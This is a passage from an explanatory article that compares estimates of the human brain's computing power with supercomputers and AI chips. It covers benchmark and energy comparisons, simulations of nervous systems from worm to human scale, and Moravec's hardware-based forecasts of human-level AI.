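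The brain's 10^17 is also a maximum, and an unrealistic one. To reach it, 10^14 synapses would have to carry 1,000 impulses a second each, or 10^15 synapses would have to carry 100 each, and the brain has far too little energy for either. At Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 impulse a second per synapse, the total is 10^13 to 10^15 impulses a second. If we compare average use for both, the computers of 2007 would have matched between 370 and 58,000 brains.

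All of these results count one impulse as one instruction. A simple processor takes four instructions to add a synaptic weight to a neuron's stored voltage, because it has to fetch both numbers, add them and store the result. At that rate, the computers of 2007 match the maximum impulses of 16 people instead of 64. If each impulse takes 100 instructions, in line with the 100 FLOPs at the top of Carlsmith's range, the computers fall short of one person's maximum.

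In the second part of their 2012 article, Hilbert and López explain that they chose instructions per second because statistics in that unit were widely available, and that it has no theoretical advantage. The ratings came from Dhrystone, a short test program whose results favour some processor designs over others. Hilbert and López also had to convert supercomputer speeds from FLOP/s to that unit. They couldn't account for better software, which let a computer in 2007 do things that an equally fast one couldn't have done in 1986.

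### The 500 fastest supercomputers

TechRadar (2011) compared the combined computing power of the supercomputers on the TOP500 list with that of one brain. The total for June 2011 was 58.9 petaflops (5.89 × 10^16 FLOP/s). The article called this half a brain because "the consensus" for a brain was at least 100 petaflops, but it gave no source for that consensus. It also mentioned estimates of 10 and 1,000 petaflops, which would make the total equal to almost six brains or a seventeenth of one. Thore Graepel, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft, told the magazine that he didn't think people were even sure what the brain's computing power was.

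The TOP500 total has since grown more than 300-fold. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), it rose from 14.99 exaflops (1.499 × 10^19 FLOP/s) in November 2025 to 18.73 in June 2026. It reached 19.57 exaflops in November 2026, only about 4% more, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Announcing that list, TOP500 (2026) noted that the top ten had not changed since June and that only 27 systems were new, the fewest ever.

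The table shows these totals divided by six estimates of the brain's computing power: the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's range (10^13, 10^15 and 10^17), Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for a spiking network (10^18) and for cell chemistry (10^25), and Dettmers's 10^21. The last column shows how many of the 500 machines reach each estimate on their own.

| Brain compute estimate (FLOP/s) | Brain-equivalents, June 2011 | June 2026 | November 2026 | Machines that reach it alone, November 2026 |
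|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5,900 | 1.9 million | 2.0 million | 500 |
| 10^15 | 59 | 19,000 | 20,000 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 0.59 | 187 | 196 | 27 |
| 10^18 | 0.059 | 19 | 20 | 5 |
| 10^21 | 0.00006 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 10^25 | 0.000000006 | 0.0000019 | 0.0000020 | 0 |

Faster machines changed the result by a factor of about 330 over fifteen years, whereas moving from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other changes it by a factor of 10,000.

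The combined speed of all listed supercomputers passed 10^15 flops no later than 2008, when a single machine, Roadrunner at Los Alamos, reached that speed. The total was still below 10^17 flops in June 2011 and was 8.21 × 10^18 flops (8.21 exaflops) in June 2024 (Balci, 2026, *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*). If it grew steadily between those dates, by about 46% a year, it crossed 10^17 flops in 2012 and 10^18 in 2018. At the same rate it would reach 10^21 flops in about 2037, but at the pace of the latest half-year it would take more than 40 years.

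These totals leave out some large machines because submitting results is voluntary. The Next Platform (2025) names the Chinese national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois among those that don't. China's LineShine, in Shenzhen, first appeared on the list in June 2026, in first place with 2.198 exaflops, and accounted for well over half of that list's growth. Still, the missing machines would have to be 50 times as powerful as all the listed ones combined for the total to reach 10^21.

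### Why 500 machines don't make one

TOP500 gets its total by adding the Linpack scores of 500 machines tested separately. A single run across all of them would perform badly, because the processors in a Linpack run constantly depend on each other's intermediate results. Light in a glass fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to cover the 11,000 kilometres from LineShine in Shenzhen to El Capitan, the second-fastest machine, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. A LineShine processor goes through about 85 million clock cycles in that time and would be idle for most of them.

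The sum makes more sense for jobs that don't depend on one another. Suppose a program could do a brain's tasks at 10^15 FLOP/s, and every machine had enough memory for it. The 500 machines could then run about 20,000 copies at once, but they couldn't run one copy 20,000 times as fast. Similarly, 500 people can read 500 novels in a week, but they can't read one novel in 20 minutes by taking a page each, because none of them would be able to follow the plot.

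Adding the machines together also makes little difference to whether supercomputers have passed the brain. LineShine alone has about a ninth of the total computing power and, like the total, exceeds every estimate in the table up to 10^18 but falls short of 10^21 and 10^25. Even the slowest machine on the list, at 2.857 petaflops, exceeds the 10^15 estimate.

### A machine's speed depends on the test

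According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), LineShine runs at about 80% of its theoretical peak speed on Linpack. On another test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), it reaches 0.022 exaflops, a hundredth of its Linpack score. The scores differ because the tests differ in how often the machine can reuse each number it fetches from memory.

Linpack solves a system of equations in which each equation can contain every unknown, and the computer spends most of its time multiplying large blocks of numbers. Multiplying two blocks of 1,000 by 1,000 takes about 2 billion FLOPs but needs only 2 million numbers as input. Each number is used in 1,000 multiplications, so memory can easily supply the numbers fast enough.

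HPCG solves equations like those for heat spreading through a solid, where the temperature at each point depends only on the points next to it. Almost all the coefficients are zero, and the program stores only the rest. It does only one multiplication and one addition for each coefficient it fetches. A 64-bit coefficient takes up 8 bytes, so a chip whose memory delivers 1 trillion bytes a second can do at most 250 billion FLOP/s on this task. If its circuits can do 25 trillion, at least 99% of that capacity goes unused.

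A program that follows individual spikes would have more in common with HPCG than with Linpack, because it would fetch a synaptic weight, add it to a voltage, and perhaps not need that weight again for a second or more. If HPCG is the better guide, supercomputers compare much less favorably with the brain. The ten highest scores in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) add up to 96 petaflops, slightly less than one brain-equivalent at 10^17. On Linpack the same ten machines add up to 8.6 exaflops, or 86 brain-equivalents. Japan's Fugaku is ninth on Linpack but third on HPCG, where it runs at 3.6% of its Linpack speed.

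Lower precision raises the result. The HPL-MxP test lets a machine do most of the work with shorter numbers and then refine the answer until it is as accurate as with 64-bit arithmetic. El Capitan scores 16.7 exaflops on this test, 1.809 on Linpack and 0.0174 on HPCG. If one brain performs 10^17 operations per second, El Capitan equals 167 brains on HPL-MxP, 18 on Linpack and 0.17 on HPCG. LineShine gains only a factor of 3.6 from the shorter numbers, because it has no chips designed for low-precision arithmetic.

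Another measure, traversed edges per second (TEPS), leaves out arithmetic almost entirely. It is the unit behind the communication method. Graph500 ranks computers by their TEPS on a huge network of points and links (the edges). The computer starts at one point, follows every link to that point's neighbours, then every link from those neighbours, and so on until it has reached every point it can. Each link can lead to a distant part of the memory or to another processor, so the speed depends mainly on how fast the machine moves data.

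According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, the brain performs at up to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, as much as ten times what supercomputers achieved at the time. Matching it would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. Measured in FLOP/s, Japan's K Computer alone had already reached 8 × 10^15 in 2011.

Measuring in TEPS avoids having to guess how many FLOPs are equivalent to a spike, a guess that accounts for a factor of 100 in Carlsmith's range. But the test leaves out most of what happens at a synapse. A Graph500 search only checks whether it has already visited the point at the other end of a link, and it has no synaptic weights to apply or adjust.

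### AI chips against eight billion brains

Most new computing power now goes into AI data centres rather than machines on the TOP500. Their chips are designed for low-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures this computing power in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports Epoch's figure for November 2026 as 15.8 million H100-equivalents in the largest known AI data centres. Tom's Hardware gives a figure of over 15 million for the whole world. If ITPro's figure is right, the world total must be higher than 15.8 million, since Epoch tracks only 96 sites.

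An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so 15.8 million of them could reach about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That is 800 times the TOP500 total, although the TOP500 measures speed at 64 bits. Even if every listed supercomputer sped up as much as El Capitan does with lower-precision numbers, the H100s together would still be more than 80 times as fast.

If a brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s, the TOP500 together equal only a fiftieth of a brain, while the AI chips equal 16 brains. Epoch's two largest sites, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, have 2.1 million H100-equivalents between them, so at least one of them exceeds 10^21 FLOP/s by itself. These are peak speeds, and a real program would get less.

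The AI chips still have far less computing power than all human brains combined. At 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, eight billion brains total 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s, five times the capacity of the chips. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the chips match 16 million people, and at 10^17 they match 158,000.

That gap could close quickly. According to Epoch, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would match eight billion brains in 2028, assuming 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, in 2033 assuming 10^15, and in 2038 assuming 10^17. Each tenfold increase in the estimate per brain delays the date by only two and a half years. A forecast that machines will soon have more computing power than humanity therefore depends less on neuroscience than on whether chip sales can keep growing at this rate for a decade. Even a correct forecast would cover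 only computing capacity.

### How much more efficient the brain is

LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, about 2.1 million times the roughly 20 watts a brain uses. This ratio compares only energy use, whereas efficiency is work divided by energy. The brain would be 2.1 million times as efficient only if doing its work took all of LineShine's 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

A fairer comparison uses FLOP per joule. One watt is one joule per second, so LineShine's 52 gigaflops per watt equals 5.2 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. For the brain, we divide the brain compute estimate by 20 watts. The result is how much computer arithmetic would be enough to replace what the brain does with one joule.

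The table also shows how much power a computer would need to reach each estimate. One column assumes the efficiency of LineShine on Linpack, and the other assumes that of an H100 at its 16-bit peak. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Neither column includes cooling.

| Brain compute estimate (FLOP/s) | Brain's FLOP per joule | Power needed at LineShine's efficiency | Power needed with H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
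| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 190 watts | 7 watts |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 19 kilowatts | 700 watts |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 1.9 megawatts | 70 kilowatts |
| 10^18 | 5 × 10^16 | 19 megawatts | 700 kilowatts |
| 10^21 | 5 × 10^19 | 19 gigawatts | 700 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 5 × 10^23 | 190 terawatts | 7 terawatts |

If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it is about 1,000 times as efficient as LineShine and 35 times as efficient as an H100. At 10^17 FLOP/s, both advantages are 100 times larger. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the H100 needs less power than the brain for the same amount of computing. Whether the brain is more efficient, and by how much, therefore depends on the estimate of its computing power. The choice of supercomputer matters far less. KAIROS, a small French machine that leads the efficiency ranking, gets 73 gigaflops per watt, 40% more than LineShine.

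The type of work matters more. LineShine performs about a hundredth as many FLOPs per joule on HPCG, so if a brain's tasks were as memory-intensive as that benchmark, every figure in the LineShine column would be about 100 times higher. At 10^15, LineShine would need 1.9 megawatts instead of 19 kilowatts.

In 2011, TechRadar repeated IBM's prediction that a computer to rival the human brain would need its own nuclear power station. LineShine has since passed that article's highest estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^18 FLOP/s, using about 4% of the output of a large reactor. Eight billion human brains run on 0.16 terawatts. Matching them with H100s, at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, would take 5.6 terawatts, more than all the world's power stations now generate on average.

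## Simulated nervous systems, from a worm to human size

If a human brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, LineShine has the computing power of about 22 brains. Since 2005, researchers have simulated networks of neurons on larger and larger machines, and several of these networks had as many neurons as a human brain. None of them behaved like a person or an animal. Simulating the 302 neurons of a small worm takes very little computing power, but nobody has fully reproduced the worm's behaviour either.

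### Runs with millions to billions of neurons

In October 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated one second of activity in a network of 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses, using 27 ordinary processors. Each neuron followed the two equations of the Izhikevich model. The run took 50 days, so the network was about 4.3 million times slower than a brain. It produced rhythms like those that scalp electrodes record in people. To save memory, the program regenerated the synapses at every time step, so no synapse could keep a change and the network could not learn. Izhikevich said that one second of simulation was no significant contribution to neuroscience, and that he had wanted to find out what a run of this size would take.

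In 2009 a team at IBM simulated 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses on Dawn, a supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and announced that it had exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. Each synapse had its own strength, which could change with the activity of the neurons on both sides of it. Storing the network, including its synapses, filled Dawn's 144 terabytes of memory, or about 16 bytes per synapse. Simulating one second of activity took roughly ten minutes.

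The IBM team also estimated that simulating a human brain would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Lawrence (2017) pointed out in *Living Together* that the world's fifty fastest supercomputers combined already had about that much computing power. He wrote that people still couldn't simulate a brain because they didn't understand how it works.

Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project in Switzerland, called the cat claim a hoax in a letter to IBM. IBM had simulated each neuron as a point, which has no branches and adds up all its input in one place. Markram argued that anyone with a big enough computer could run a billion such points, and that the result was less complex than an ant's brain. His own project simulated far fewer neurons in much more detail. By 2015 it had modelled a piece of rat cortex the size of a grain of sand, with about 31,000 branched neurons, many kinds of ion channel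 and some 37 million synapses.

Markram was right that matching a cat's neuron count is not enough to simulate its brain. IBM's network used average connection patterns from anatomical studies, not the wiring of any one animal, and it couldn't do anything a cat does. But more detailed neuron models would not necessarily have helped. Markram's network didn't produce behaviour either, and Carlsmith found that simple models often predict real neurons' spikes fairly well.

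Two simulations from 2025 show how much more computing power the extra detail requires. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues simulated patches from 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex, with 4.1 million point neurons and 24 billion synapses. One second of activity took about 15 seconds to simulate on 32 graphics chips. Kuriyama and colleagues simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and divided each neuron into many compartments, each with its own voltage and currents. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to simulate on 145,728 nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. The two networks had almost the same number of synapses, but the detailed one ran at about half the speed on about 4,500 times as many processors.

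*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the mouse simulation ran at 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Running it in real time would take 32 times as much, or about 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. For 86 billion neurons this comes to 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, very close to the figure scaled up from the work of Beniaguev and colleagues. Both figures measure the computing power needed to reproduce a detailed neuron model, not to do the brain's tasks.

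Other teams concentrated on size. In 2012 IBM simulated 530 billion neurons, six times the human number, on the supercomputer Sequoia. These were simplified units designed for a future chip, and IBM said it had not built a realistic simulation of the brain. In 2013 Japanese and German researchers simulated 1.7 billion randomly connected neurons on the K Computer to test their software. Markus Diesmann of the Jülich Research Centre, one of the project's leaders, expected that machines running at 10^18 FLOP/s could simulate a whole human brain at the same level of detail.

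The Digital Brain, a Chinese project, simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses in 2024. Its builders tuned the model to brain scans, and it then reproduced the slow changes in blood oxygen that a scanner records in a resting person. It also responded to pictures in a visual task. The earlier networks did less than this, but matching scans is a weak test of the simulated neurons, because each point in a scan averages the activity of a very large number of neurons over several seconds.

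Diesmann's group now plans a human-scale run on JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich that can perform 10^18 FLOP/s. The largest network that Golosio and colleagues ran for their paper describing the software had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and used 1,024 graphics chips of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. To find out whether larger networks would fit, they built only four processors' shares of the network, on a single node, and measured the memory used without simulating any spikes. They only projected a network with the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, although Futurism's *Computer Brain*, which reported the JUPITER plan in January 2026, wrote that the team had already demonstrated one.

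They also estimated that 3.5 × 10^13 connections is about a tenth of the number in the human cortex. By that estimate, the planned network would have less than a third of the cortex's synapses. Diesmann told *New Scientist* that large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones, which would be a reason to attempt the full run. No result of that run seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

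Feng and colleagues were the first to simulate a nervous system of human size, using CerebroSim on LineShine. The simulation has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Each neuron is "leaky integrate-and-fire", meaning that it adds incoming spikes to a voltage that slowly leaks away, and fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. The computation took about 48 minutes, but the researchers don't state how much brain time it covered, so nobody can compare its speed with a real brain's.

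The output was a record of which neurons fired and when. Feng and colleagues show this record for 5,638 neurons in a part of the cortex that processes touch, once with normal settings and once with settings meant to imitate epilepsy. They describe the epileptic pattern as more clustered and less stable, but don't compare it with recordings from patients.

| Run | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Time to compute one second |
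|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 27 processors | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | Two equations | 50 days |
| IBM "cat-scale", 2009 | Dawn, 147,456 processors | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | Points, with learning | about 10 minutes |
| IBM, 2012 | Sequoia, 1.6 million cores | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Simplified chip design | 26 minutes |
| K Computer, 2013 | 82,944 processors | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | Points | 40 minutes |
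| Digital Brain, 2024 | 14,012 graphics chips | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Points | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 32 graphics chips | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Points | 15 seconds |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | 32 seconds |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Points | not stated |

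### Why memory and communication set the limit

CerebroSim ran at 24.4 petaflops, only 1.1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. This is close to LineShine's score on HPCG, a test that depends mostly on memory. The percentage is low because of the steps such a program repeats throughout the simulation. At every time step, it updates each neuron's voltage and identifies which neurons have fired. It then sends those spikes to the processors that hold the receiving neurons, and adds the weight of each synapse involved to the receiving neuron's voltage.

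The synapses have to fit into memory before the simulation can start. The 18,432 LineShine nodes in the run had about 1,180 terabytes of fast memory and 9,400 of slow memory. At IBM's 16 bytes each, 10^14 synapses take up 1,600 terabytes, which is more than the fast memory can hold. With 10^15 synapses, the upper figure for a human brain, they would take up 16,000 terabytes, more than the whole machine can hold.

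The program also needs an index to find the right synapses when a spike arrives. CerebroSim ran as 294,912 separate processes, 16 on each node, and each process held its own part of the network. A conventional index has an entry for every neuron that might send a spike. For 86 billion neurons at 8 bytes per entry, each process would need 688 gigabytes, but it had only 36 gigabytes available. Feng and colleagues therefore gave each process entries only for the neurons connected to it.

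Once the synapses are in place, most of the arithmetic circuits sit idle while the synapses are fetched from memory, as they do on HPCG. A LineShine node can fetch about 8 trillion bytes a second from its fast memory and perform up to 120.6 trillion FLOP/s. If it fetches 16 bytes and does one addition per synapse, it processes 500 billion synapses a second and uses 0.4% of its arithmetic capacity. Real programs are slower at this step when the receiving neurons are scattered across memory, but updating the voltages takes more arithmetic per byte.

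Spikes also have to travel between processors, which Golosio and colleagues call the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons. In CerebroSim, each process had to reach about 19,000 others on average, with messages of about 357 bytes. Supercomputer networks typically need packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed, so sending each message separately would use only about 4% of a link's capacity.

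Feng and colleagues bundled messages going the same way and relayed them from one processor to the next. They also made use of the time a spike takes to travel along an axon. This delay averaged about 76 time steps in the model, so most messages could be in transit while the processors worked on the steps before the spikes were due to arrive. These changes made the program 59 to 262% faster than one using standard communication software.

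Adding processors doesn't remove the problem, because each processor then has less computing to do while it waits for messages. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 made the program only about 1.5 times as fast.

Limited memory makes the communication problem worse by forcing a network onto more chips. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single recent graphics chip is fast enough but holds at most 288 gigabytes, so the network would have to be split among four to seven chips that exchange spikes.

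CerebroSim saves memory by regenerating synapses when they are needed, as Izhikevich did. It computes a neuron's connections from a fixed formula and a starting number, so it gets the same connections every time. In a test on a small part of the network, this and the smaller index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The method works only if synapses never change, as in CerebroSim. Feng and colleagues give a different reason for leaving out learning, which is that biologists don't know enough about its rules to set them for a whole brain.

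Regeneration also shows that little of the network comes from a real brain. CerebroSim divides the brain into 19,968 small regions and takes the strength of the connections between them from scans. That gives at most 400 million measured numbers for 100 trillion synapses, or one for every 250,000 synapses. Random draws fill in the rest, so if memories and skills lie in the strengths of particular synapses, the network does not contain those of any real person.

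### A worm that fits on a home computer

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about one millimetre long. Its usual form, the hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons. Even with the detailed Hodgkin-Huxley equations, at about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating the whole nervous system would take only about 3.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s. LineShine's Linpack speed would be enough for six billion such simulations, or six million if each neuron needed a thousand times as much computation.

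The worm's wiring is also known. In 1986 John White and colleagues published the first map of it, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through electron microscope pictures. It showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 electrical synapses and 2,000 junctions with muscles. Such a map is called a connectome, and about ten more of this species have followed.

A real worm crawls, searches for food, follows smells, avoids harmful temperatures and sleeps. It can also learn to approach an odour it has encountered with food. The volunteer project OpenWorm, which started in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls, but its simulated nerves drive the body without receiving any feedback from it.

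BAAIWorm, a worm simulation from 2024, connects 136 detailed neurons in a closed loop with 96 muscles and a body in simulated fluid. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. The model doesn't include the rest of the nervous system or the worm's other behaviours.

All these models lack data on the strength of the synapses. A connectome shows which neurons touch and how large the contact is, but not how strongly one neuron affects the other, and often not whether it excites or inhibits the other. Measuring these effects directly takes delicate recordings from a dissected worm, one or a few cells at a time.

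BAAIWorm's neuron models were checked against recordings from only five neurons, and the other neurons were assigned values by type. The synapses were then adjusted until the activity resembled that of real worms. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that many different settings often fit recordings of this kind, so a good match doesn't prove that the model has the same settings as the worm.

The worm's neurons also signal with chemicals that spread beyond the synapses. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that change how neurons respond, and some of them act within seconds. Researchers have matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated single neurons and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the anatomical map, partly because of this wider signalling. According to Zanichelli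 and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

Another gap is that biologists only partly understand what makes particular synapses grow stronger or weaker as a worm learns from experience. Copying the wiring of a trained worm wouldn't show how to train another. The wiring also varies more between worms than people once thought, with up to 40 or 50% of synaptic connections differing between two worms of the same age and sex.

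The body determines what signals the neurons receive next. When a worm bends, its muscles, the surrounding fluid and the smell at its nose all change, and each change produces new signals. A model without this feedback can crawl in a set rhythm but can't correct its course. Modeling the feedback accurately requires measurements of the senses and muscles as well as the nerves.

Another approach skips the biology and trains an artificial network to predict neural activity directly. In 2024, Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated that reaching about two minutes would take 30 times as much data, or roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would predict only neural activity and would not simulate senses or movement. No published recordings cover 90% of the worm's neurons.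 One of the better datasets covers about 150 neurons in the head, sampled 1.7 times a second.

### The fruit fly's wiring and what it predicts

In *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, Collins (2018) argued for starting with insects because researchers lacked both the data and the computing power to emulate a human brain. He thought a virtual insect might be possible within 20 years. Computers have since become powerful enough to simulate human-sized networks of simple neurons, but detailed wiring data for a whole brain still exist only for small animals.

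The largest complete connectome of this kind maps the brain of a female fruit fly. The FlyWire project published it in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons in electron microscope images, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million person-years, although better software is quickly reducing this work. The largest piece of human brain mapped in such detail measures one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

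Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly map into a working model. They used simple leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are also used in many of the large runs, as *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the sending neuron's likely chemical signal determined whether it excited or inhibited the receiving neuron. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and help start feeding. It also predicted parts of the grooming circuit.

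This is evidence against the view that simple neurons were the main fault of IBM's network. Shiu's neurons are as crude as the ones Markram criticized, but the model made correct predictions about a real animal because its wiring came from one. CerebroSim has about 600,000 times as many neurons and has not yet made such predictions. The comparison is limited because tasting sugar uses a short path through the brain and might need less detail than learning or navigation. Shiu's model does not include learning, neuropeptides or spontaneous activity.

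In March 2026 Eon Systems published a video of a simulated fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds, and presented it as a whole-brain emulation in a body. The company had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. The combination is useful, but the video doesn't show that a copied nervous system produces the fly's movements.

In a real fly, the circuits that coordinate the legs are mostly in the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. In males, the cord has about 33,000 of the central nervous system's 166,000 neurons. The FlyWire map covers only the brain, so Eon's fly uses a few output neurons of the brain model to choose and steer actions. Separate controllers compute the leg movements and are mostly responsible for the realistic walking.

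Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, reserve the word "emulation" for models that produce the right output through the same internal causes as the original. A video can't show whether a model does this. A stronger test would be to switch off the same neurons in the model and in living flies and check whether both lose the same behaviour. Another would be to shuffle the model's brain wiring. If the simulated fly still walked and groomed as before, its behaviour wouldn't depend on the connectome.

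### Missing measurements and other routes to intelligence

More computing power can't easily replace the missing measurements. Even if the only unknown were whether each of the worm's 5,000 chemical synapses excites or inhibits, there would be 2^5,000 possible combinations, a number with more than 1,500 digits, and no computer could try them all. Fitting a model to recordings avoids trying them all, but it works only if the recordings are good enough to distinguish a correct model from an incorrect one.

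Computing power still matters for large brains. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* points out that large spiking models are too slow to run repeatedly with different settings. At CerebroSim's 48 minutes per run, trying 1,000 settings would occupy most of the world's fastest supercomputer for more than a month. Faster machines would help researchers use detailed recordings of a human brain if they had them, but no current method can record every spike from 90% of the neurons in any animal.

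These cases show that a machine with enough capacity to simulate a nervous system won't reproduce its behaviour without the right parameters. They don't show how much computing an AI system built on other principles would need. A worm simulation has to take its parameters from worms, but an AI system gets them from training on a task. ResNet-152, for example, got the weights it uses to recognise pictures from training rather than from measurements of a brain.

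## Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts from hardware parity

The best-known forecasts of human-level AI based on the brain's computing power came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who made the retina estimate, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both relied on computers as powerful as a brain becoming cheap, which they expected in the 2020s. Moravec expected researchers to work out the methods for human-level AI once they had such computers, while Kurzweil thought the methods would come mainly from studying the brain.

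### Moravec's date for a $1,000 brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) measured computing power in instructions rather than FLOPs. He had put the retina's processing at 10^9 instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated that matching human behaviour would take 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS. That is 1,000 instructions a second for each of 10^11 neurons, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate assumed efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons at a time without imitating each cell. At one byte per synapse, they would also need 100 terabytes of memory.

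Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, or a thirtieth of his estimate. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took Kasparov's close match with Deep Blue as support. This support is weak because nobody had measured that fraction. If the estimate had been ten times higher, the fraction would have been one three-hundredth, which would have sounded just as plausible.

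To estimate when computers would reach 100 million MIPS, Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. Computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. An AI program in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS available, so reaching 100 million would take between 17 and 18 more doublings. That gives 2016 if capacity doubles every 12 months, 2024 if it doubles every 18 months and 2033 if it doubles every two years. Moravec forecast that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

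Moravec thought machines would take longer to match every human skill, until about 2048. He compared human abilities to a landscape slowly flooding as machines improve, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks.

This was not his first date. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed the earlier ones:

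| When he made the forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | before 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose because he changed his method. He first compared switching in neurons with switching in circuits. He then scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and later by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. His hardware forecast from the late 1970s was about right, since the fastest supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few times 10^12 instructions a second. By then, however, his estimate for the brain was 100 times his 1974 figure.

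### Why cheap machines might bring the methods

*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online extract from Moravec's book *Robot*, opens with the claim that computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive. Moravec (1978) had already given his reasons in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, where he wrote that the computers of the time were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match people at seeing and hearing. He compared AI to early aviation, in which inventors with weak, heavy engines struggled to get off the ground. With enough power, he argued, even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers can improve the wings after some experience with bad aeroplanes.

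Moravec believed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems but couldn't run them, so they spent their time looking for shortcuts that might not exist. On faster machines, they could test competing methods and build on whichever worked best.

Moravec argued in his 1998 paper that history supported this view. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Researchers who had used computers costing millions of dollars in the 1960s were using $10,000 workstations by the mid-1980s. AI progressed slowly during this period, but after 1990 the power available to a typical AI program doubled every year, and by 1998 programs could read text, recognise speech and drive cars across the country.

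Faster machines also changed which methods were practical. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed letters relied on hand-made detectors for parts of each letter. Above 100 MIPS, the programs could learn from examples and read unusual typefaces.

Computer chess kept improving through AI's slow decades because companies such as IBM lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. This suggests that other areas of AI might also have improved with the same hardware, but chess suits fast computers unusually well, since a chess program can look further ahead just by running faster. The same approach failed at Go, which has far more possible moves. AlphaGo beat a leading Go professional in 2016 only after its developers combined search with trained neural networks.

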